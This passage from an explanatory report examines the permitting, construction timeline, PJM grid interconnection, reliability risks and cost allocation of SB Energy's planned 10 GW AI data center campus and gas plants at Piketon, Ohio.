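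Many other data centers avoid Corps permits, which Willson (2026), in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, attributes to a court ruling that narrowed the Clean Water Act. The Piketon project needs the federal permit because some of its streams and wetlands are still federally protected. Ohio regulates the isolated ones.

### What the March groundbreaking began

The March groundbreaking was only a ceremony, as nobody had yet applied for the wetlands permit or for permission to build a gas plant. SB Energy will almost certainly miss its target of starting work on the power plant in 2026.

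SB Energy can already clear and grade some of the land. In October, Salley found an approved stormwater authorization in the state's records, but cautioned that the records did not show final approval for every facility or for full-scale construction. This kind of authorization sets rules for keeping mud out of streams, but does not allow a developer to fill a stream or wetland or to install a turbine.

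Ohio law also forbids clearing or excavating a large power plant's site before the siting board certifies the plant, so any grading in 2026 would probably be for the data centers. Air rules have traditionally barred developers from pouring a power plant's foundations before they have an air permit. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in September 2025 that it planned to let them start earlier on parts that emit nothing, which could save a few months. Data center buildings need no siting certificate, though any large emergency generators need a permit from Ohio EPA. SB Energy could therefore make substantial progress on the first buildings before any work starts on the gas plant's site.

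### What FAST-41 does

The campus gained FAST-41 coverage on June 16, becoming the program's first project in high-performance computing. The Army Corps leads the federal review. Under FAST-41, federal agencies must publish a timetable and account for delays, and opponents have two years to sue over a federal permit instead of the usual six.

FAST-41 does not waive any permit, change the standard for granting one or guarantee approval. It binds state agencies only if the state opts in, so its effect on the gas plants is limited because their two main permits come from Ohio.

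In August 2026 Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, reported these dates from the federal timetable and SB Energy's notice:

- **May:** the Army Corps receives the paperwork.
- **July 10:** the environmental review begins.
- **December 23:** the review ends.

The whole process would take about seven months, and the review itself five and a half.

The December 23 date is probably no longer current, because the September delay over the cultural site came after Heatmap's report and Ohio EPA still has to decide on its certification.

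Limits on tree cutting to protect bats could make a short permit delay longer. SB Energy said in its FAST-41 notice that northern long-eared bats and other bat species might live on the site. The Fish and Wildlife Service generally asks developers in Ohio to cut trees only from October through March, when the bats are not roosting in them. If the permits arrive in April 2027, clearing wooded land might have to wait until October. Much of the site is farmland, so the wait may affect only a small part of it.

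### Is the federal review too fast?

A federal agency must write a full environmental impact statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. Otherwise, a shorter environmental assessment is enough, as the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in a pipeline case. The Corps is preparing only an assessment for Piketon.

That choice drew most of the criticism. Raw Story's *Trump alarms red state with power plant bombshell* (2026) includes some of the reactions. Emily Pontecorvo, a Heatmap reporter, pointed to the combination of the biggest fossil fuel power plant ever built in the country, the lighter review and a seven-month schedule. Darrel Rowland, a longtime Ohio journalist, asked, "Where have southern Ohioans heard this before?" Environmentalists complain that recent changes to the federal rules let agencies ignore effects on the climate.

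Heatmap asked the Corps why it had chosen the shorter review, but Heatmap's August report includes no answer. The government has made a general public case for speed. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) quotes the council's director, Emily Domenech, who said the campus would advance President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI and that she wanted it to move "efficiently and transparently" through permitting. *Trump Tells Big Tech He’ll Fast-Track Fossil Fuel Plants to Power AI* (Martin, 2026) reports that Trump has also promised technology companies he will fast-track fossil fuel plants for AI.

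A more specific defense of the assessment is that the Corps is deciding whether a company may fill certain streams and wetlands, and an assessment is a common form of review for that. In its 2025 *Seven County* decision, the Supreme Court also told judges to give agencies wide deference on how much to study. Congress allows one year for an assessment, so a schedule of five and a half months is fast but plausible. It may still be optimistic, because the Corps missed its assessment deadlines more often than any other agency from mid-2023 to mid-2025.

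But this defense leaves the gas plants largely unexamined at the federal level. SB Energy's July plans put them on 770 acres, while the wetlands application now covers less than 500 acres and, according to the company, leaves out some of its projects. If both figures are right, the Corps is not reviewing the whole gas plant site and may not be reviewing any of it.

In a letter, the environmental law group Earthjustice had already objected to the Corps' rules on projects with several connected parts or phases. It called the Corps' approach to "segmentation" (splitting one project into separate reviews) inappropriate. The letter was not about Piketon, but the complaint seems to fit it well.

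The Department of Energy (DOE) could conduct the missing environmental review of the gas plants. Building on federal land or with large federal investment typically triggers such a review, and the US government will probably own the plants. But SB Energy asked for no DOE permitting support in May, and in August the federal timetable listed only the Corps permit and the wildlife consultation. If opponents sue, the lack of a review for the gas plants would probably be a stronger argument than the speed of the wetlands review.

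### The public meetings

Residents first saw plans for the gas plants at a July open house in a YMCA gymnasium in Waverly, the county seat. More than 100 people came, according to Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country’s Largest Gas Power Plant*, and there was no sign of organized opposition. A company official said the trade deal covers 9.2 GW of the 10 GW, and SB Energy would arrange the other 0.8 GW itself.

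Some residents objected. Gina Doyle, a retired healthcare worker who lives about three miles from the site, has campaigned for years for recognition of cancer risks from the uranium plant and worries that the project could further harm the area. She said almost no one else in the community openly opposed it, because so many families had worked at the old plant and wanted the jobs back. Dennis and Deborah Hopkins, who would see the gas plants from their front windows, had turned down an offer for their property.

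Tony Montgomery, a county commissioner, said officials had asked what would happen if the project stopped being viable in 5 or 10 years and left the county with buildings it could not reuse. They were still working on an answer. He thought the potential jobs and investment outweighed the concerns.

Ohio EPA took comments on the stream and wetland permits at the Pike County YMCA on November 4. WKKJ's *Public Meeting(s) on Part of Massive Data Center Planned for Pike County* (2026) also mentions an Ohio EPA "antidegradation hearing" on November 12, apparently about the gas plant, but the station could not confirm it and thought the agency had probably rescheduled it. Ohio holds such hearings when a project would add pollution to streams, so the plant probably needs a wastewater permit.

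WKKJ's account gives the times and places of these meetings but not what residents said at them. It says anyone could understandably be "confused and bewildered", which is fair with several agencies holding separate meetings on different parts of one project.

The siting board's hearing on December 10 at Piketon High School has more legal weight than an open house because residents testify under oath and the transcript becomes part of the record the board considers, as Knox Pages explains for another Ohio gas plant. Given the board's recent approvals, residents are probably more likely to win conditions on noise or construction traffic than to stop the plant.

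### How many workers?

Estimates of the construction workforce range from 5,000 to 35,000, but they cover different work. At the July open house, SB Energy estimated that the power plant would employ about 5,000 skilled workers, plus 400 planning and construction staff. DOE's figure of more than 10,000 also includes work outside the gas plants. In August, SB Energy's co-chief executive, Abhijeet Sathe, promised 35,000 construction jobs, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PORTS Project Shows What Big Investment Should Bring* (2026). SoftBank's figure, also 35,000, includes future phases and related parts of the project.

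The highest figure is more plausible as a count of everyone who would work there at some point than as the number on site at once. The workforce at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, one of the largest American construction projects of recent decades, peaked at about 9,000.

The estimate of 5,000 workers for the gas plants is more believable, and a region within driving distance of Columbus could probably supply many of them. But the developers of the Fairfield and Pickaway plants will probably be hiring in 2027 and 2028, when the first Piketon plant needs workers.

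The permanent workforce would be much smaller. SB Energy expects 110 people to operate the power plant, out of 2,500 permanent jobs for the whole project.

### The earliest dates for each phase

The first 800 MW of data centers should open in 2028, whether or not the gas plants are running. According to Heatmap, that phase will rely mostly on AEP Ohio's existing power infrastructure.

In July SB Energy planned a first gas phase of 2 GW, to start operating by the end of 2028. In the later applications, the phase is 1.7 to 1.77 GW. If the siting board issues a certificate in mid-March 2027 and the air permit arrives at about the same time, the builders would have 21 months to get the first phase running by the end of 2028.

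Recent large gas plants in Ohio took much longer than that.

| Plant | Capacity | Siting certificate | Start of operation | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carroll County Energy | 700 MW | 2014 | 2017 | More than 3 years |
| South Field Energy | 1,182 MW | 2016 | 2021 | About 5 years |
| Guernsey Power Station | 1,875 MW | 2017 | 2023 | More than 5 years |

These are all combined-cycle plants, and their developers spent part of the time raising money. Construction itself took roughly three years.

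The first plant at Piketon appears to be simple-cycle, a type that can take 18 to 24 months. The July posters listed three GE Vernova turbines: the small LM2500, the mid-size 6F and the large 7HA.02, which would be part of a combined-cycle system. The first plant would probably use mainly the two smaller models, which are quicker to install.

Two other large projects show how quickly work can proceed after an air permit when the turbines are ready. Homer City had its first two large turbines in place a year after its permit. In Texas, Pacifico Energy received an air permit for its GW Ranch gas plant in January 2026 and promised first power in the first half of 2027, 12 to 17 months later, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). That is the developer's own schedule, and it covers only the first units of a project of more than 5 GW.

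The first Piketon plant could start running between September 2028 and March 2029, which is 18 to 24 months after March 2027. To run by the end of 2028, it would need both permits by spring 2027, turbines that have actually been secured, construction money soon after and a finished gas pipeline. A pipeline that needs federal approval probably would not be ready in time. With so many conditions, 2029 seems more likely.

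The later plants are less certain. The next one, of about 5 GW, was still at the pre-application stage in mid-November. If it moves as fast as the first, which would take about eight months from open house to certificate, the board could approve it in July 2027. Assuming it is a combined-cycle plant that takes three years to build, it could start running in mid-2030 at the earliest.

That would bring the total to about 6.8 GW. The remaining 2.4 GW would have to come from the third plant, which has so far appeared only in a grid filing. If its application is a year behind the second plant's, it could open in mid-2031.

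| Phase | SB Energy's date | Earliest plausible date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 800 MW of data centers | 2028 | 2028 |
| First gas plant, about 1.77 GW | End of 2028 | Late 2028 |
| First two gas plants, about 6.8 GW | No separate date | Mid-2030 |
| All 9.2 GW | 2032, for the whole campus | Second half of 2031 |

The last two dates assume that Japan provides tens of billions of dollars without interruption, and that the developers can get enough large turbines and build several plants at once. SB Energy's target for the campus, 2032, fits the six years of construction that Shillcock reported in August. Even 2032 is ambitious for the full 9.2 GW. A one-year delay in financing, turbines or permits for the third plant would push completion to the end of 2032 or into 2033.

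## How would the plants and the campus connect to the grid?

SB Energy plans to connect both the gas plants and the data centers to PJM's grid. AEP Ohio would build new 765-kilovolt (kV) lines for them and expects power to flow in 2029. The first 800 MW of data centers is due in 2028, so it would have to use existing lines. In October 2026, PJM agreed to study the whole project outside its usual queue for new power plants. SB Energy has promised to cut the campus's demand in emergencies, but no public contract or rule requires it to do so.

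### Why not just wire the plants to the data centers?

The plan for Piketon included a grid connection from the start, as Reuters' *Softbank, AEP to Build Massive Ohio Gas Power Plant, Data Center* (2026) reported on the day of the March ceremony. The gas plants that Ohio approved in November for data centers in Fairfield and Pickaway counties will have no grid connection.

Besides providing backup, a grid connection lets the first buildings open before any turbine runs, and it gives the plants' owner other customers if the data centers open late, which matters to the Japanese lenders. It also helps with sudden changes in demand, because thousands of generators on the eastern US grid respond to them together. When thousands of AI chips train one model, they start and stop computing at the same time, so a large campus can change its demand by hundreds of megawatts within seconds.

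AEP Ohio's parent company, American Electric Power (AEP), seems to be preparing to supply the entire campus. AEP's contracted large loads rose 22 percent to 84 GW, mainly because the company counts 10.4 GW for SB Energy's campus (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). A contract for 1 or 2 GW might have been enough if the grid only had to cover the gap between the campus's demand and its own generation.

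### Existing lines and new ones

The enrichment plant left the site with unusually good grid connections. A group of utilities built two coal plants with more than 2 GW of capacity in the 1950s to supply it. According to Power Magazine, the site's promoters advertised that lines at three voltages, the highest 765 kV, could deliver as much as 4,860 MW to the site. A 345 kV substation connects it to both PJM and MISO, which operates a neighboring grid across much of the Midwest.

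The 4,860 MW figure comes from marketing material and is not a reservation of capacity for SB Energy. The power the lines can deliver on a given day depends on what else they are carrying. Other companies also have plans nearby. Centrus Energy is preparing to expand its uranium enrichment at Piketon, and the nuclear company Oklo plans a 1.2 GW power plant in Pike County to support Meta's data centers. Even all 4,860 MW would be less than half of what the full campus needs.

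AEP Ohio would add several 765 kV lines and four substations. The best-documented line, Baku-Gavin, would run about 51 miles. The Ohio Power Siting Board scheduled a public hearing on it for October 27 in Jackson (Salley, 2026, *Hearing set Oct. 27 in Jackson on 51-mile Baku-Gavin line*). Gavin is an existing AEP station beside a coal plant on the Ohio River, and Baku is presumably a new substation at the campus. These lines are separate from the roughly 300 miles of 765 kV line that AEP is developing with partners to serve growing demand elsewhere in the region.

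High voltage matters because of the current. For the three-phase power that these lines carry,

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage).

Delivering 10 GW takes about 7,500 amperes at 765 kV and 16,700 amperes at 345 kV. Heat loss in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, so the same wires would lose 4.9 times as much energy at 345 kV.

Voltage also limits how much power a long line can carry while the grid stays stable. A rough guide is the line's natural loading, the level at which it needs no extra equipment to hold its voltage steady:

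natural loading = voltage² ÷ impedance.

The natural loading of a typical 765 kV line is about 2.3 GW, compared with 0.4 GW for a 345 kV line. AEP Ohio (2026) says the larger line carries six times as much, which is close to this ratio. At these loadings, 10 GW would need four or five lines at 765 kV or about 24 at 345 kV. AEP Ohio may need fewer, because a line of only 51 miles can carry well above its natural loading. But one line would not be enough, whatever its capacity, because grid planners must ensure that losing any single line doesn't overload the rest.

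### PJM's two processes

PJM handles new power plants and new customers separately. The developer of a power plant applies during a set window, and PJM studies all the applications from that window together, because each plant changes the power flows on lines that the others would use. PJM then works out which lines and substations need upgrades and divides the cost among the developers. Those who still want to go ahead sign an interconnection agreement.

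In February a PJM spokesperson told Power Magazine that the Piketon project "would be treated like any other interconnection project" and could apply to Cycle 1, which had an April 27 deadline. The study takes one to two years, so an agreement would have come between spring 2027 and spring 2028. Missing a cycle can cause long delays. Oklo said its 750 MW project in Virginia would be delayed by at least 18 months because PJM dropped it from the current cycle (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*).

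The queue is also crowded. *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026), an opinion article by the head of a power producers' trade group, reports that projects totaling 220 GW entered the latest cycle. The highest demand PJM has ever served is about 165 GW. In Ohio alone, 41.8 GW was under study, according to PJM's *2025 Ohio State Infrastructure Report* (2026). Projects that have agreements may still not get built. In April, PJM (2026) told Pennsylvania senators that about 57 GW of new supply already had agreements, and Thomas argues that many of those developers are waiting for customers and transmission lines.

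A data center applies to the local utility, in this case AEP Ohio, instead of joining this queue. The utility designs the connection and presents it to a PJM planning committee. PJM checks that the new equipment would not cause problems elsewhere on the grid.

Separate studies suit most projects, but a joint study of the data centers and gas plants would suit one like Piketon better. Engineers who looked only at the data centers would plan lines to bring in 10 GW, and engineers who looked only at the plants would plan lines to send out more than 9 GW. With both running, little power would have to flow in either direction. A joint study can test the cases that strain the lines, such as the data centers at full load with half of the plants out of service.

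### Ohio borrows a procedure from New Jersey

The State Agreement Approach made a joint study possible. Under this procedure, a state asks PJM to plan transmission for the state's policy goals and takes responsibility for the cost. On June 15, 2026, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) asked PJM to use it for the Piketon lines. Marcellus Drilling News' *Ohio Uses NJ Wind Tool to Fast-Track Piketon Gas/AI Power Lines* (2026) reports that Sarah Parrot, the commission's federal energy advocate, made the request in a letter to PJM's chief executive, David Mills.

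The letter drew little attention for nearly three months, until PJM prepared to brief its planning committee on September 8. The request was the first planning item in PJM's *Transmission Expansion Advisory Committee Agenda* (2026).

New Jersey was the first state to use the procedure, to plan lines for wind farms off its coast. The procedure existed before then, although Marcellus Drilling News calls it a tool invented for offshore wind. PJM presented its analysis of the competing proposals in July 2022, and New Jersey chose a set of projects that October. PJM and the state agreed on a second study in February 2024 (PJM, 2024).

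A state can arrange for transmission years ahead, but it cannot make a company build the power plants. In 2023, the developer Ørsted canceled two of the New Jersey wind farms that the lines were supposed to serve. Ohio could have the same problem if SoftBank's affiliate builds only some of the gas plants.

Ohio is also using the procedure differently from New Jersey, where developers proposed rival solutions through PJM's competitive planning process. AEP Ohio and SB Energy announced in March who would build the lines, three months before Ohio asked PJM for help. The siting board was already reviewing Baku-Gavin when PJM signed the study agreement. It is unclear how much freedom PJM has to recommend different lines or a different builder.

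### What the October agreement gives the gas plants

PJM filed the signed study agreement with FERC on October 13. The agreement lets the project's gas plants skip the ordinary queue, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *SoftBank Ohio Gas Plants Get Express Lane Around PJM's Clogged Queue* (2026).

The project in the filing is larger than the one the Department of Energy announced. Utility Dive's *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* (2026) gives about 10 GW of load and about 10.2 GW of gas-fired generation. That is 1 GW more gas than the 9.2 GW in the trade deal and nearly matches the 10.3 GW that Cape Fear Advisors counted in earlier filings, so the missing 0.8 GW of generation is probably gas as well.

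The filing also lists 77 turbines, all from GE Vernova. Their average capacity is about 130 MW (10.2 GW divided by 77), which supports the earlier evidence that SoftBank reserved mainly small and mid-size machines. The list is part of a study agreement, not an order, so it does not show whether SoftBank has secured turbines for the later plants.

A study agreement commits PJM to examine the project, but it does not by itself approve a line or give a power plant the right to connect. PJM will study the gas plants together with the load and the lines they would use, so the plants no longer have to wait for a group of unrelated projects. The time saved depends on when PJM finishes.

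PJM already had a fast track that might have suited the first gas plant. It accepts up to 10 requests a year for two years, from projects of at least 250 MW that can start within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). The first approvals went to two Engie battery projects and an expansion of an LS Power gas plant, 2.1 GW in total, which PJM expects to be online by mid-2029 (Howland, 2026, *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power*). A 1.77 GW plant due at the end of 2028 would fit those terms, but the fast track could not have covered the whole project because plants due in 2031 or 2032 would start too late.

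Other developers have reason to object, though it is unclear how many have done so formally. Every new plant uses some of the transmission lines' capacity, and PJM has to decide which plants to treat as already there when it assigns the cost of upgrades. Projects in the ordinary queue may face larger bills or have to wait for new lines if PJM counts Piketon's 10.2 GW first, while counting it last would make the Piketon project pay for the extra upgrades it requires.

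FERC has taken this kind of complaint seriously. In July it refused to waive PJM's fast-track rules for Chestnut Run, the 1,300 MW gas plant in eastern Ohio, because a waiver could harm other developers (Howland, 2026, *FERC denies waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in PJM’s fast-track review*). The Piketon request has a better legal basis because it uses a procedure already in PJM's rules instead of asking for an exception. Its best practical defense is that the new plants would sit beside an equally large load, but this works only if the plants and the load are built at about the same pace.

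There was no sign of a FERC ruling by early December. Federal law generally gives FERC 60 days to act on this type of filing, so the deadline would fall around December 12, but the agency can extend its review by asking for more information. FERC took about two months to rule on New Jersey's second study agreement, which PJM Inside Lines' *State agreement approach* lists as approved in April 2024. If FERC rejects the Piketon agreement, the gas plants could have to enter the ordinary queue for a later cycle, and the first plant would then be very unlikely to be running by the end of 2028.

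### The first 800 MW

On paper, the existing lines have plenty of room for the 800 MW first phase, which is about a sixth of the advertised 4,860 MW.

AEP may already be preparing the connection. In April, AEP (2026) showed PJM's planning committee a $156.6 million plan to connect a customer to its Don Marquis station, near Piketon. The plan includes a new station called Monza, two short 345 kV lines to it and a completion date of December 31, 2027. The customer may be SB Energy, since the place, voltage and date all fit. The names fit too, since Monza and Baku both host Formula One races. This evidence is suggestive at most, and AEP's slides do not identify the customer as SB Energy. AEP still listed the project as at the scoping stage.

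Even with enough transmission lines, PJM may not have enough power plants. In its December 2025 auction for capacity from June 2027 through May 2028, PJM fell about 6.6 GW short of its reliability requirement. The supply it secured exceeds forecast peak demand by 14.8 percent, compared with a target of 20 percent. PJM sets the target so that supply shortages should force it to cut off customers no more than about once in 10 years.

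An extra 800 MW would widen that 6.6 GW gap by about an eighth. It is half a percent of PJM's peak demand of roughly 160 GW, so the first phase is unlikely to cause blackouts by itself. But PJM is adding many such customers at once. In January it forecast that summer peak demand would grow by about 3.6 percent a year for a decade, driven largely by some 30 GW of new data centers by 2030. PJM made that forecast before it knew about the Piketon power plants, so it may have left out most of the campus too.

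The later phases could put much more strain on the grid. The table assumes the campus has 800 MW at the end of 2028 and grows evenly to 10 GW by the end of 2032. It compares the results if the trade deal's 9.2 GW of gas plants open on their earliest plausible dates with the results if they open a year later. Negative numbers mean the site has power to sell.

| End of year | Campus demand | Draw on the grid, plants on time | Draw on the grid, plants a year late |
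| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 0.8 GW | −1.0 GW | 0.8 GW |
| 2029 | 3.1 GW | 1.3 GW | 1.3 GW |
| 2030 | 5.4 GW | −1.4 GW | 3.6 GW |
| 2031 | 7.7 GW | −1.5 GW | 0.9 GW |
| 2032 | 10.0 GW | 0.8 GW | 0.8 GW |

The worst year in this example is 2030, when a delay to the second plant, which is about 5 GW, would leave the campus drawing 3.6 GW from a region that may still be short of supply. SB Energy could avoid this by opening buildings more slowly, but its lease with OpenAI gives it a reason not to.

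### Why 9.2 GW of plants cannot guarantee 10 GW

The campus would still need the grid after all the plants open. Suppose it draws a constant 10 GW and the plants are combined-cycle blocks of 1,300 MW. On a hot day, their output falls by perhaps 8 percent. The table shows the difference between generation and demand for both the 9.2 GW in the trade deal and the 10.2 GW in the October filing.

| Situation | With 9.2 GW of plants | With 10.2 GW of plants |
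| --- | --- | --- |
| Every unit running, mild day | −0.8 GW | +0.2 GW |
| One block out for maintenance, mild day | −2.1 GW | −1.1 GW |
| One block out, hot day | −2.7 GW | −1.8 GW |
| Two blocks out, hot day | −3.9 GW | −3.0 GW |

Operators try to schedule maintenance for spring and fall, so the last row describes a bad day. But a campus with no grid connection would have to be ready for it. To keep 10 GW running with two blocks out on a hot day, it would need

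10 ÷ 0.92 + 2.6 ≈ 13.5 GW of plants,

or nearly 50 percent more than the trade deal provides. Smaller turbines would reduce the need for spares, because each breakdown takes away less power. With an average size of about 130 MW, the 77 turbines have some advantage here. They still need maintenance, though, and a gas turbine typically spends 5 to 15 percent of the year out of service. If a tenth of the 10.2 GW is unavailable, the plants supply 9.2 GW and the campus is 0.8 GW short.

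On many days the computers will use less than 10 GW, and the plants could supply all the power they need. PJM and AEP Ohio still have to keep lines and generators ready for the days when the plants can't.

### What happens when gigawatts disappear

Grid operators have time to bring in other power for a planned shortfall, but not for a sudden one. Generators across the eastern grid turn in step at 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If a large plant fails, demand on the remaining generators exceeds the power they are producing, so they slow down slightly until their controls respond. If a large customer disconnects, they speed up.

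A much smaller loss of demand occurred in Virginia in July 2024, when a fault on a transmission line made about 60 data centers switch to their own backup power. The grid lost roughly 1,500 MW of demand in seconds, and frequency rose to about 60.05 Hz. Local voltage also rose, and operators had to switch off equipment that normally supports it.

If frequency changed in proportion, losing the first nine Piketon buildings, about 5.3 GW, would raise it by about 0.17 Hz, and losing the full 10 GW would raise it by about 0.3 Hz. Losing all the gas plants would lower it by at least as much, to about 59.7 Hz or lower, because most generators can cut output more easily than they can raise it. At 59.5 Hz, relays in much of the eastern grid start to disconnect customers automatically to prevent a wider collapse. These are rough estimates, but few events on the eastern grid have brought the frequency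 that close to 59.5 Hz.

All the turbines would stop at once only through a shared failure, such as a fault at a main substation or the loss of the only gas pipeline. Losing even half of the plants' 9.2 GW would be serious. PJM normally keeps enough fast reserve to replace its largest single generator, about 1.5 GW, and half the plants' output is about three times that.

A sudden loss of either the plants or the data centers could cause problems on the lines around Piketon before it endangered the whole grid. If 4.6 GW of generation stopped while the computers kept running, the same amount of power would suddenly flow in from elsewhere. Voltage near the campus would fall, which could make more equipment shut down. If the computers stopped while the turbines kept running, power would suddenly flow out and voltage could rise. The site is safest when the plants and data centers either stay connected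 together or disconnect together, because the flow of power between the site and the rest of the grid then changes little.

Engineers reduce these risks by dividing a site among several substations and by requiring equipment to stay connected through brief disturbances. PJM can be strict with power plants about staying connected. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM drops Oklo advanced nuclear project from interconnection study cycle* that PJM dropped Oklo's Virginia project because the company never showed that the project could stay connected through a sudden fall in voltage. The same requirement is at least as important for the Piketon data centers, since their backup systems may disconnect them from the grid to protect the computers. The study that PJM has agreed to do is the natural place to set that requirement.

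### The promise to cut demand in emergencies

SB Energy has pledged to either cut demand or supply backup power during grid emergencies or severe weather. In its March fact sheet, the Department of Energy did not say how many megawatts the campus would cut, how quickly or for how long, or who could order the cut. It also named no penalty for refusing.

A large enough cut in the campus's power use could replace much of the backup it needs from the grid. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from the startup Emerald AI lowered the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25 percent for three hours. A cut of that size at Piketon would free 2.5 GW, enough to make up for a 1,300 MW block being shut down for maintenance on a mild day, even with only 9.2 GW of plants. It is uncertain whether this would work with millions of chips. Training can usually pause for a few hours, but people using a chatbot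 expect an immediate answer.

High electricity prices alone are unlikely to make the campus use less power. SB Energy expects about $430 billion from its data center contracts, which cover 8.8 GW. If all the contracts run for 20 years, that is about $280 for every megawatt-hour the computers could use, before counting the value of the chips. Wholesale electricity rarely costs that much. In most shortages, OpenAI and SB Energy would lose money by stopping, so they would probably do so only if someone paid them or a rule required it.

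PJM tried to write such a rule, under which new large customers would have had to bring their own new power supply or risk being among the first to lose power when the grid was under stress. PJM (2026) told Ohio lawmakers that it aimed to move data centers without their own generation onto backup power before any homes lost electricity, and that it expected the rule to be in place by the end of 2026. The first 800 MW at Piketon would have been an obvious candidate for these early cuts if it opened before the gas plants.

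The PJM Governors' Collaborative (2026) supported the idea in a June letter to PJM's chief executive, which called for a guarantee that PJM's 67 million customers would not lose power before large data centers. PUCO (2026) told FERC in September that the rule should apply only to data centers and cryptocurrency miners, not to traditional manufacturers.

On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads. It found that curtailing large loads without matching new generation intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Four days later, PJM filed the agreement that would let the Piketon gas plants skip the queue.

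That leaves much of the decision to Ohio. PUCO could require cuts through the rates and service terms it approves for AEP Ohio's customers, or AEP Ohio could write them into its contract with SB Energy. The existing contract may already require some cuts, but its terms are not public. SB Energy could also join PJM's voluntary programs, which pay customers to cut demand. In a severe enough shortage, PJM can already order utilities to disconnect customers, but utilities usually do so by switching off local circuits in rotation. Without a specific arrangement for the campus, homes in southern Ohio could lose power while the data centers keep running.

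## Who pays, and what happens to other customers' bills?

SB Energy has promised to pay for the new power lines, and no Ohio utility is set to own the gas plants and charge its customers for them. But as of early December 2026, no public contract or rate appears to require SB Energy to keep its promise. Even if SB Energy pays, the campus could raise other people's bills through PJM's capacity market, especially if the data centers open before the plants.

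### The promise and the paperwork

In its March press release, the Department of Energy described the project as coming "at no cost to American families". The Department of Energy fact sheet from the same day contains three commitments about cost:

- SB Energy will pay for the $4.2 billion of new transmission.
- SB Energy and AEP "will agree to" a dedicated data center rate, under which the project pays for new power plants and lines whether or not it uses the power.
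- SB Energy will make surplus generation and transmission capacity available to the grid.

AEP Ohio was more careful, writing that SB Energy's payment is meant "to help avoid" higher transmission rates. It said the two companies would explain their "proposed cost-recovery approach" in later filings. In August, SB Energy's co-chief executive, Abhijeet Sathe, went further than either statement. He told an Ohio Manufacturers' Association conference that "we're going to generate an electron for an electron" and promised that the company would pay for all of the project's transmission.

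| Commitment | What would make it binding | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $4.2 billion for transmission | A contract with AEP Ohio, with security if SB Energy cannot pay | No public contract |
| A dedicated rate for lines and plants | A rate that Ohio regulators approve, and a contract to buy the plants' power | Neither is public |
| Surplus power for the grid | A grid connection agreement with PJM | Study agreement awaiting a federal ruling |
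| $40 million for local communities | A final agreement with Pike County | Non-binding term sheet |

The Department of Energy listed the $40 million in the last row as a commitment in March. *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reports that Pike County's commissioners did not approve a term sheet with SB Energy until November 18, hours after lawyers had finished it. The county's lawyer told the meeting that no money would come until the two sides signed a definitive agreement.

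How much other customers risk on the power lines depends largely on when SB Energy pays. They risk little if it pays AEP Ohio in full before construction. But "cost recovery" usually means that a utility invests its own money and earns it back through rates over several decades. In that case, AEP Ohio's other customers could have to cover the remaining cost if SB Energy stops paying. Under the State Agreement Approach, Ohio takes responsibility for the cost of the lines, which protects customers in other states but means Ohio customers would likely cover any shortfall.

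### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The Trump administration says the project delivers on the president's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Amazon, Google and other large technology companies signed the pledge, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. They agreed to negotiate dedicated rates with utilities and states, and to pay for the electricity and infrastructure their data centers need.

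The pledge is voluntary, so a household whose bill goes up cannot use it to claim a refund. Its terms become enforceable only when someone writes them into a contract or a regulator includes them in a rate. The Department of Energy describes the Piketon project as aligned with the pledge, but that does not mean SB Energy is legally bound by it.

### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

Ohio already has a binding rule that does part of what the pledge describes. In July 2025, PUCO, the state's utility regulator, ordered AEP Ohio to create a separate tariff for data centers (PUCO, 2025). The order adopted a settlement among AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others. *Data centers, not Ohioans, to pay grid upgrade costs* (Zuckerman, 2025) reported that ratepayer advocates claimed victory.

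Under the tariff, a large new data center pays for at least 85 percent of the capacity it has reserved, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years, including up to four years of building up to full demand. It also has to show that it can afford the payments, and it owes an exit fee if it cancels.

If SB Energy reserves 10 GW but only the first nine buildings open, drawing 5.3 GW, it would still pay for 8.5 GW. AEP Ohio would therefore collect most of the money it expected, and SB Energy would have a strong reason not to reserve more than it expects to use.

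The tariff probably applies to the campus by default, since the campus is a very large new data center that AEP Ohio is to connect. But Ohio law lets a utility and a big customer negotiate a special contract if the commission approves it. The "dedicated" rate that the Department of Energy mentioned could be the 2025 tariff or such a contract.

The tariff doesn't match the federal promise in scope or length. AEP Ohio delivers electricity but does not own power plants, because Ohio split the two businesses more than 20 years ago. Under its tariff, AEP Ohio can make SB Energy pay for wires, but the owner of the gas plants would need a separate contract to be sure of recovering the cost of the plants.

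The 12-year limit is also short compared with the life of a transmission line. If AEP Ohio invested the $4.2 billion and recovered it evenly over 40 years, then after 12 years

$4.2 billion × 28 ÷ 40 = $2.94 billion

would remain. If the campus closed at that point, and AEP Ohio's 1.5 million customers had to cover all of it, they would owe about $1,960 each, plus interest and profit. This is close to a worst case. Other customers might want the lines by then, and SB Energy's lease with OpenAI runs for 20 years. An upfront payment or a longer minimum term would remove most of the risk.

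In August 2026 the commission also required data centers to notify AEP Ohio when they plan to increase their electricity use, according to The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026). The order responded to AEP Ohio's own request for regulatory relief, as Ford (2026) explains in *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs*. Advance notice should help with a campus that plans to grow from 800 MW to 10 GW in about four years, but it doesn't by itself determine who pays.

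### Upgrades beyond the $4.2 billion

A campus this large may overload lines far from Piketon. PJM's study should show which ones need upgrades. Who pays for an upgrade depends on how PJM classifies it:

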